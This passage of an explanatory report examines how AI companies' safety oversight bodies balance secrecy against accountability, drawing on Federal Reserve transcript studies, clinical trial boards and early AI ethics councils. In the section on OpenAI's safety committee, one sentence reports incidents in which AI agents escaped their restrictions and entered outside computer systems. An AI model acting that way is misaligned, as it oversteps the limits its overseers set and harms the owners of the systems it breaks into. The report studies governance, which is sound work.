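# Confidentiality and accountability in the deliberations of AI companies' safety oversight bodies

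## What are AI companies' oversight bodies, and which parts of their work can be secret?

An oversight body is a board, trust, committee or council that an AI company sets up to check its own decisions or advise on them. These decisions include whether to release a new AI model, who runs the company, and what to do after something goes wrong. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each had at least one such body. Most of these bodies meet in private. Outsiders usually learn who the members are and sometimes what they decided, but seldom what they read, who disagreed, or why one side prevailed.

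Companies set up such bodies partly because of gaps in the law. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft Anthropic's structure in 2023 as its outside lawyers. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they write that the company's founders acknowledged that laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies as they constrain the makers of other powerful technologies, and wanted a legal design that would commit the company to safety while it earned profits. If a company's own body is meant to partly substitute for outside law, outsiders have good reason to ask whether it does so, and the body's privacy makes that harder to determine.

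### Four kinds of body

The most familiar kind of oversight body is the corporate board, which supervises a company's management and can hire and dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

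A board can also hand part of its work to a few of its members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the news site TechCrunch. That is a veto. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. In October 2026 it had two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

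A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for certain people or for a stated purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's own announcement, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of Anthropic stock that is worth nothing as an investment but lets them elect and remove directors. This power covered one of five directors at the start and four of seven by October 2026, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The trustees do not run Anthropic, and their stock gives them no vote on who is chief executive, but they choose most of the directors who vote on that.

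Management safety committees consist of a company's own staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, reviews the risks of new models and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Members of such a group probably see more raw evidence than board members do, but they work for the people they advise.

Outside advisory councils are the opposite. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat. They were to consider hard cases such as facial recognition at four meetings that year, but could only advise. Google ended the council on 4 April 2019, the month its first meeting was planned.

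One company can have several oversight bodies at once. When OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026, they addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, which they said were all responsible for overseeing safety.

Meta's Oversight Board doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. It is a panel of outsiders, funded through a trust, that rules on whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. In the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trust's funders commit that they and their platforms "intend to follow the Oversight Board's individual content decisions". This commitment is weaker than a duty to obey, but much stronger than anything Google promised its council.

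### Secret from whom, and answerable to whom

Confidentiality is a rule or practice that limits who may learn what a body saw, said or decided. When a document is called "confidential", readers therefore also need to know from whom, and until when. For example, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft of its registration statement, the document that US law requires before a public sale of shares, in June 2026. The regulator could read the draft, but the public had to wait about four months, until 26 October, for the public version.

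A company can also withhold information from its own overseers. Under the 2023 arrangement, the LTBT's trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. But according to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse for reasons that include protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. In 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Outsiders should therefore check that a body sees everything in private before trusting it for that reason.

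Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A body that explains its decisions in a yearly essay but takes no questions is therefore not accountable. It also matters to whom a body is accountable, because staff, managers, investors, regulators, courts and the public want different things from it.

The LTBT's trustees answer mostly to each other and to Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues list no regulator, employee or member of the public among those who can enforce the trust, although it exists to further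 "the long-term benefit of humanity". Lawyers call this a purpose trust, meaning that it serves a goal and has no particular beneficiaries who could complain that the trustees had failed them.

People who can quit can also impose consequences on an oversight body, even if its charter doesn't mention them. OpenAI's board had no legal duty to satisfy the company's employees in 2023, but when it fired Sam Altman, their threat to quit helped to reverse the decision within four days.

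Outsiders who have no right to question an oversight body can still look for evidence about it. Public verifiability is the extent to which they can check a body's powers, independence and conduct from evidence rather than assurances. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its SSC in September 2026, called for this standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, so his appointment should not be taken as an assurance about them.

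### Eight layers that can be open or closed

People often argue about whether a body should be "transparent" as if this were one choice. It is at least eight:

- Membership: who sits on the body, who put them there, and what other interests they have.
- Legal powers: what the body can do, and who can overrule it, change it or abolish it.
- Evidence received: the test results, incident reports and briefings that members read.
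- Discussion: what members said to each other, including drafts.
- Votes and dissents: how the body divided, with or without names.
- Decision: what the body resolved.
- Reasons: a public account of why.
- Compliance: whether the company then did what the body decided or advised.

A company can disclose some parts of an oversight body's work and keep others secret, and it can also disclose only some of the facts about a single part. Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment as a director without saying who had made it, and loops had to work out by elimination that it was the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

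In the table, "open" means anyone can read the material, "partly" means outsiders get a summary or can infer something, and "closed" means they get nothing on a regular basis. The column for OpenAI's 2023 board covers only the dismissal of Altman, as it looked at the time.

| Layer | Google's council, 2019 | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenAI's SSC, 2026 | LTBT, 2026 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
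| Membership | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open, except who sat on a given case |
| Legal powers | Open: advice only | Open in outline | Partly: final say on releases | Partly until October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement | Open |
| Evidence received | None on record | Closed | Closed | Closed | Partly, within rulings |
| Discussion | Summary promised | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
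| Votes and dissents | None on record | Closed | Closed | Closed | Partly: dissents without names |
| Decision | None on record | Open | Partly: a release implies consent | Partly: new directors | Open |
| Reasons | Report promised; council ended first | One phrase | Mostly closed | Partly: a yearly commentary | Open |
| Compliance | Nothing to comply with | Open: Altman back in four days | Closed | Partly: seats filled or vacant | Open: Meta publishes responses |

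None of these bodies opened its discussions to the public, not even Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes more than the others about almost every other part of its work. In practice, the companies differ mainly on what the body may do and see before its discussions and what it explains afterwards.

Some of the "partly" cells cover quite different cases. For instance, the LTBT's published reasons include a closing commentary in the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) intends to publish every year. A yearly commentary can describe the trustees' general view of the company, but it comes too late for people who need a particular decision explained the week it affects them. The SSC's disclosure is limited after incidents. Сизов reports that in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems, Kolter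 had made no public comment on them, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view.

### Reasons for secrecy

Five reasons come up again and again, and each covers fewer layers than companies tend to claim for it.

Candour is the most general reason for confidentiality. Members may speak more frankly and dissent more readily when nobody will publish their remarks (the candour effect), though they may also prepare less carefully when nobody will examine their work (the loss of a discipline effect). The candour effect is a reason to keep the discussion private, and perhaps to leave names off votes, but not to keep the decision itself secret, because members have to stand behind it in any case.

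Security is a reason to keep some evidence secret. A safety committee may read how a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and publishing that would cause the harm the committee exists to prevent. The committee will also need to cut such details from some of the reasons it publishes for its decisions. But it can usually announce that it delayed a release over a security risk without describing the method of attack.

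Trade secrets, such as training methods, customers, unreleased products and prices, are also mostly in the evidence. Securities law has a workable way of handling them. Anthropic's October filing came with 33 exhibits, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Each redaction is marked, so readers can see where something was removed, and cites the rule that permits it. That rule covers only information that the company treats as private and that is not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. An oversight body could redact its own reports in the same way.

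Legal exposure is a more awkward reason for secrecy. Minutes can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a board that explains in detail why it dismissed someone may be sued for defamation. That justifies careful wording and sometimes delay, in the discussion and reasons layers. But sometimes the exposure a company wants to avoid is accountability itself, because a court could question the decision and impose consequences. If a body cites legal risk every time it stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it is being prudent or evasive.

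Personal privacy covers the identities of employees who report problems, people named in complaints, and customers whose data appear in incident reports. An oversight body can often protect these identities by removing names from the evidence.

People under a confidentiality rule need to know where it applies. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal at OpenAI, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Their account is disputed. But whoever was right about the dismissals, staff who cannot tell what they may share will share less, including with the oversight bodies that depend on them for information.

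### Reasons for openness

The case for openness also differs by layer. Openness deters capture, the process by which a body comes to serve the people it should check, and openness about membership and legal powers matters most for this. Kahn notes that one LTBT trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There may be nothing wrong with such a move, but it bears on how independent trustees are, and outsiders can weigh it only because both jobs were public.

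When a body's membership is public, readers can also check what the company says about its overseers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, describes the LTBT as a body meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees that October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Readers may disagree, but they can check that judgement against the trustees' public backgrounds.

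Correcting errors requires evidence and reasons. An outside expert who learns only that a committee approved a model cannot spot a flaw in the test the committee relied on. Trust depends more on seeing reasons and compliance over years. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges this in the foreword to the company's benefit report, writing of its progress that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

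An oversight body in conflict with management may also need help from staff, investors, regulators or the press, who can give it only if they know in time that a conflict exists and what it is about. The body therefore needs to decide and explain its reasons promptly. Minutes released ten years later would be useful to historians but would come too late to win the body support.

### Why legal powers are a separate question

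None of the five reasons for secrecy does much to justify hiding a body's legal powers, and these were the part of the LTBT that stayed obscure longest. In their 2023 account, the lawyers disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, but not how large it had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, found no override, and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

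Even the trust's everyday powers were uncertain. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Morley and colleagues had described only a right to advance notice of certain actions. Trustees with only that right would still have to persuade directors to act.

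Anthropic filed the trust agreement on 26 October as one of the exhibits. Two days later, Mowshowitz cited the filing to argue that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, a claim readers could now check against the filed text.

A company has good reason to keep a test report secret if it contains dangerous technical detail, but that reason doesn't apply to a clause about who can outvote whom. The best argument for hiding such a clause is probably that a hostile investor could plan around its thresholds, but the stockholders who could use an override would have to know its terms anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep those terms from everyone else.

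## Does privacy make committee members more candid?

There is decent evidence that privacy makes members more candid (the candour effect), but most of it comes from one committee at the US central bank. The same committee provides the best evidence that scrutiny makes members prepare more carefully (the discipline effect). Both effects depend on whose opinion the members worry about, so it's risky to apply the results to an oversight body when the AI company chooses its members.

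### What the theory predicts

Economists who study committees usually start from career concerns. Members want the committee to decide well, but they also want to look competent, because their future jobs and professional standing depend on it. They have more reason to do their work well when outsiders can see more of it. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) expected this incentive to be strongest for newcomers, because outsiders have largely made up their minds about veterans.

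However, some kinds of openness can make an expert's decisions worse. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2002) distinguishes between outsiders learning what an expert did and learning how it turned out. The first can lead to worse decisions because it encourages experts to conform.

A member of a release committee may read a test result suggesting that a new AI model is unsafe when nearly everyone expects it to be safe. The member gains by acting on the result if outsiders will eventually learn whether the model caused harm. But if outsiders will learn only how the member voted, acting on it risks looking incompetent, because a competent reviewer would probably have seen evidence that the model was safe. In the 2003 version of a paper finalized in 2005, Prat concludes that an expert in this position has a reason to ignore useful private evidence and do what people expect an able expert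 to do.

This is awkward for AI oversight, because a committee can easily publish its votes, but the consequences of its decisions are often hard to see. If a committee approves a model and nothing goes wrong, the committee may have judged well or just been lucky.

Committee members also have to think about how their disagreements look. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, assume that competent members all see the same truth while incompetent ones guess, so disagreement is a sign that somebody is incompetent. Even the losing side therefore wants to present a united front once the committee has decided.

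Privacy doesn't fully solve this, because outsiders can still infer something about the members from the decision itself. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three that should make an unusual change only if all three members privately favour it. Let π be the share of experts who are competent. If the committee makes the change, outsiders infer that all three agreed and estimate the probability that any given member is competent as π(1 + 2π + π²)/(1 + 3π²). If it makes no change, the estimate is π(7 − 2π − π²)/(7 − 3π²).

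When π is 0.5, making the change raises each member's reputation to about 0.64, and doing nothing lowers it to 0.46. Members who care enough about that gap will sometimes make the change when only two of them believe in it. So secrecy can distort a decision too, even when members are honest with one another.

Economists also disagree about whether openness makes members conform or dissent. Members who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform. In Gilat Levy's 2007 model, as Hansen and colleagues describe it, members know how able they are, and openness leads them to take contrarian positions more often. A published dissent may therefore reflect a real concern or a confident expert's wish to stand out.

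David Stasavage studied members who represent others and want to seem loyal to them. According to Swank and colleagues, such representatives may posture in public by proposing whatever their own side most wants, but can compromise more easily in private. This would matter for an oversight body with separate seats for, say, employees and investors.

People can also be candid and still give poor reasons. The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that secrecy can lower the quality of reasons, because speakers who never face the public can fall back on narrow interests. Chambers also thought that a large audience tempts speakers to flatter it. A safety committee member might honestly say in private that delaying a model would annoy an important customer, but the committee could hardly publish that as its reason for releasing a risky model.

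### How the Federal Reserve's committee lost its privacy

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them speak at its eight regular meetings a year, but only twelve can vote at any one time.

Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. In October 1993, while Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed over its secrecy, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the transcripts existed. The 17 years' worth of transcripts surprised even many of the Fed's other top officials, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

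The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the rule to future meetings. Greenspan had opposed the change and warned Congress that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The rule still applied when Ben Bernanke, now a trustee of the LTBT, joined the committee in 2002.

This gave researchers a rare opportunity, because closed discussions normally leave no record to study. They could compare what the same people said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the public would read them. The members hadn't asked for the change and most hadn't expected it, so they probably didn't change their habits in advance.

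### Members disagreed less

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time, and members without a vote 19.3%, but only 7.5% of formal votes were dissents. (Meade's article originally gave 28% and 34% for spoken disagreement, and some later writers may still use those figures, which she has since corrected.) Published votes therefore understated disagreement even when members thought their discussion was private. Meade cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions.

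In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used these data to compare the years before and after the discovery. They report that members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. In the 2004 working version, they also found a change in members' opinions on the "bias", the committee's hint about which way rates might move next.

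Swank and colleagues counted voting members' dissents in the same data. They compared 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after it, leaving out 1993 itself because it is hard to know who knew what that year.

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes counted | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
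| Formal dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Formal dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Meetings with three or more spoken dissents | 9 | 4 | −56% |

Spoken dissent fell by almost half, from about 15% of opinions to about 8%. But dissenting votes fell by even more, and the transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently, because the Federal Reserve had published their votes all along. This makes it harder to attribute the fall in spoken dissent to the transcripts.

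Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes once they allowed for economic conditions, which suggests that part of the fall in the raw counts came from the economy. Swank and colleagues doubt that the committee's job had become easier. By their count, it changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and more often departed from the direction it had hinted at. They suggest instead that members had started to settle their differences before the meeting. Either way, the 44% fall probably overstates how much the transcripts alone reduced disagreement.

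### Members prepared more and argued less

Counting dissents misses most of what people do in a meeting, so Hansen and colleagues analysed what members said, using software that sorts words into topics such as inflation or trade. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members reported on the state of the economy, most after weeks of gathering information. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. More preparation should show up mainly in the economic discussion, and more deference in the policy discussion, where members had already heard Greenspan's proposal.

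After the discovery, the average member spoke about 30% more words in the policy discussion, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. They were reading out longer, more technical speeches and interrupting each other less, much as Greenspan had feared.

These averages are weak evidence of cause and effect. The economy changed over those eight years, and after 1993 staff lightly edited the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared junior with senior members. If worry about reputation caused the change, newcomers should have changed most, because they still had reputations to make. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis reserve bank, had similarly said that young presidents with families to feed tended to oppose the governors more gently.

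The researchers measured experience by each member's years of work in the Federal Reserve system. They then estimated how much more a newcomer changed after 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years of experience. This method cancels out anything that affected everyone at a particular meeting, such as a recession, and each member's fixed habits. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the years before the discovery, pretending that the change had come in October 1990.

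| What newcomers did, compared with veterans | After the real change in 1993 | After the pretend change in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +78% | −27% |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
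| Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All the 1993 results in this table are statistically significant, and none of the 1990 results are. Hansen and colleagues reasonably treat the 1990 results as noise from a smaller sample. Still, the count of numbers cited in the economic discussion, perhaps the most natural measure of preparation, rose as much after the pretend change in 1990 as after the real one in 1993. The time spent on data topics is better evidence for the discipline effect, because it rose after the real change and fell after the pretend one.

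The evidence for conformity is also weaker than it first looks. A 3.5% rise in the probability of not dissenting means that members' estimated chance of dissenting fell by about three percentage points, from about one in seven. That drop isn't trivial, but it lost its statistical significance when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40, although its size hardly changed. When they used the hand-coded record of dissent that Meade and Stasavage had used, they found no significant difference between junior and senior members, though the estimate was in the same direction.

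### Did the committee decide better?

Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects against each other by measuring influence, or how much the topics one member raised turned up later in what colleagues said. After 1993, newcomers became more influential with the committee as a whole and with Greenspan. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the pull towards conformity. They don't claim that interest-rate decisions got better, and a member can influence what colleagues talk about without being right.

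*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) does try to judge the decisions. It uses a statistical model of the committee from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. By these estimates, openness worked better in recessions and secrecy in booms. Openness was better overall for someone who minds both kinds of error equally, mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates.

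The same study found that openness increased conformity among governors and reduced it among regional presidents. If that's right, openness can affect candour differently even among members of the same committee. But the results rest on strong assumptions, including that every member is either an expert who knows the true state of the economy or a less informed person trying to appear to be one.

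People can also get around requirements to be open. Swank and colleagues predicted that a committee forced to publish its discussions would move the real argument to an informal meeting beforehand, and they found some signs of this at the Federal Reserve. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited governors before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later, Greenspan did this at a board meeting the day before, which regional presidents didn't attend and which Meyer remembered as a more genuine exchange than the official meeting.

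In the economists' model, this can leave the public worse off than a fully closed committee would, because the people at the informal meeting agree on a position without hearing what everyone else knows. But informal meetings can't explain everything that happened at the Federal Reserve. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors other than Greenspan from their analysis and looked only at the regional presidents, whom the chairman didn't visit, their main results got stronger.

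The Bank of England gets some of both effects by publishing transcripts of only part of its rate-setting meetings. The committee meets over two days. Members debate freely on the first and give prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but none of the first. Members can therefore think aloud on the first day but still have to defend a position on the second. Of the eight layers of an oversight body's work, this discloses the reasons while keeping the discussion private.

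### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate why a middle option might work better than either full openness or full secrecy. Suppose preparing for a meeting takes a member 1.5 units of effort and is worth 1 unit to them for its own sake. Scrutiny raises that value by 2 if the body publishes transcripts with names, by 1 if it publishes reasons without names, and by 0 if it publishes nothing.

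Suppose also that dissenting from the majority has a 0.2 chance of averting a loss of 10, an expected benefit of 2. Dissent carries a personal penalty of 0.5 without named transcripts and 3 with them, because of the embarrassment if the member turns out to be wrong.

| | Named transcripts | Unnamed published reasons | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from preparing | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
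| Gain from dissenting | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| What the member does | Prepares, stays silent | Prepares and speaks | Speaks unprepared |

The member both does the reading and says what they think only when reasons are published without names. That changes if the company can see who dissented, whatever the public sees, and tends not to reappoint dissenters. If the penalty for dissent outside named transcripts rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, dissent brings the member a net loss of 0.5 under both unnamed reasons and secrecy, so the member stays silent under all three arrangements.

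With the other numbers fixed, the middle option works only while the penalty for an unnamed dissent is less than 2 and the scrutiny from published reasons adds more than 0.5. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI company's oversight body. A body could easily fail the second condition by publishing reasons so vague that a member could have written them without reading anything.

### Why clinical trial monitors keep results from the sponsor

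In many large clinical trials, doctors and patients don't know who is getting the new treatment. A data monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians, reviews the results during the trial. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, for example because the drug is hurting people or is already clearly working. Until it recommends changing or stopping the trial, the board normally keeps the comparison between the treatments from the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, even though the sponsor pays for its work.

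Data monitoring committees in clinical trials keep early results confidential mainly because those results fluctuate a lot. A sponsor who saw them might want to stop the trial when they happened to look good, or change the analysis plan when they looked bad. Doctors who heard about them might stop enrolling patients or treat them differently.

A trial of the obesity drug Contrave shows how misleading early numbers can be. In 2015 its maker, Orexigen, released an interim analysis based on about a quarter of the trial's planned events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths). Patients on the drug had about 41% fewer of them. At about half of the planned events, the difference was only 12% and could easily have been due to chance. By then, the disclosure had damaged the trial too badly for it to finish as planned.

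Trial boards are a useful comparison because the sponsor often appoints and pays the members. Rules agreed before anyone has seen results protect the board's judgement. Sponsor staff typically join an open session on matters such as recruitment, then leave before the board discusses how the treatments compare. The board's charter often sets how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping the trial. The secrecy ends once the trial is over, when the sponsor and regulators can see the results and the board's records.

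An AI company usually runs the safety tests itself, so its oversight body can't keep the results from the company in the same way. The body could still hold a private session and write its criteria in advance. A clear end point would probably be harder to copy, because a company that keeps releasing new models never has all the results in.

### When the company chooses the members

Federal Reserve officials have unusually secure jobs. A full term for a governor is 14 years, and regional banks' boards appoint their presidents to five-year terms, subject to the governors' approval. Greenspan couldn't simply dismiss a colleague who disagreed. The 1993 change gave access to a broad audience of economists, politicians and possible future employers, most of whom would have to wait five years to read anything.

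Members of AI companies' oversight bodies often have more to fear from the company than from the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company staff, Google could end its council at will, and even the LTBT's trustees serve only one-year terms. Closing a meeting to the public doesn't make members more candid if the person they are afraid to contradict is in the room or will read the minutes.

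In the 2005 version of their paper, Visser and Swank give the example of the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy's advisers discussed the plan in secret. Several had serious doubts, but they kept quiet or gave way easily to the CIA officials promoting it. One of the advisers, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later admitted that he held back because it seemed presumptuous for a professor to contradict the heads of major government departments. Keeping the public out did not remove this pressure, because the people who intimidated him were in the meetings.

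For such members, publicity may make dissent safer. If a trustee objects to a product in private and the company later drops them quietly, outsiders will probably never connect the two events. If the objection was public, the company has to explain the removal. Privacy could therefore make these members less candid. There is no direct evidence of this from an AI company, but it follows from the same reasoning about reputation used to predict silence at the Federal Reserve.

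Research on committee voting gives some support to the idea that privacy makes members more candid. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma studied members who differ in both competence and bias, and found that public voting leads to better decisions when the biases are large, while secret voting does better otherwise. A member who hopes for a job at the company, or owes a seat to its chief executive, may well have a large bias. One LTBT trustee became an Anthropic executive in 2026, which shows that a trustee can go on to work for the company, though not that this trustee's judgement was biased.

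The discipline effect may carry over better, since anyone can be embarrassed by sloppy work, but it requires readers, such as colleagues, who can recognise sloppy work. Swank and Visser, in *Committees As Active Audiences*, argue that members prepare more to impress each other than to impress outsiders, and that this motive grows with the size of the committee. The motive may therefore be weak on Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee. With only two members, each would also know if the other had written an unsigned dissent.

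Complete silence can also distort decisions. In *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, Renes and Visser report a laboratory experiment with committees that cared about how observers rated their ability. When committees could make statements, the statements were often uninformative, and observers learned to discount them. When they couldn't, they distorted the decision itself more often to look good. An oversight body that never explains itself might be under similar pressure to choose whatever looks decisive. Publishing its reasons would at least give its members another way to show that they had done their work.

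## What happened to early AI ethics councils that worked in public or in secret?

Four advisory bodies that companies set up in the 2010s differed widely in how open they were. DeepMind's ethics board kept even its members' names secret. A panel for DeepMind's health business could tell the press whatever it liked. Google named the members of its 2019 council before they had done any work, and cancelled it nine days later. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, published some reports and gave other advice in private, until nine members publicly resigned in 2022.

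Openness didn't save any of them. It did determine how much outsiders learned when a company went its own way.

| | DeepMind's ethics board | DeepMind Health's panel | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Secret | Public | Public | Public |
| Power | Possibly legal control of DeepMind's most advanced AI | Advice, free publication, own budget | Advice | Advice |
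| Account of its work | None | Two annual reports | None; one promised | Reports in 2019; drone report begun; resignation statement |
| End | Unknown | Google absorbed DeepMind Health, 2018 | Google cancelled it, April 2019 | Nine members resigned, June 2022 |

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian three years later that, as far as he knew, Google's offer hadn't been the best financially. DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the company's ethics and safety. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a news site.

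The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had met, discussed confidential matters, and so far served mainly to educate its members. He said that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet. DeepMind refused to name the members or describe what they discussed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's silence, arguing that a board concerned with long-term issues should care more about working well than working quickly. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also described the board's subject as distant. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, he said it focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. That distance might explain why the board had no decisions to announce,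 but it's a poor reason to keep its members' names secret.

Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the purchase. An anonymous source said the contract gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that came to exist. If so, this board had far stronger legal powers than the other three, but outsiders had no way to check.

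Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. Their membership would be a serious weakness if the board was meant to check DeepMind, though it makes sense if the board was meant to protect DeepMind from Google. Outsiders couldn't tell which purpose it had without the contract or the list of members.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have kept DeepMind's plans from competitors either. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes a passage about a gathering at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The reviewer identifies the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests. According to Mallaby, they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI.

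OpenAI launched in December 2015, about a month before Hassabis said there was nothing major to announce. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, and Musk and Hoffman may remember the meeting differently. Still, it shows that leaks to the press are not the only risk, since a guest with other business interests can use confidential information without publishing it.

In 2021 DeepMind gave up negotiating for more independence from Google. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*. The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, and noted that the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news didn't mention what had happened to the 2014 board. Outsiders had never known who was on that earlier board or what it did, so they couldn't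 tell when it stopped operating.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel

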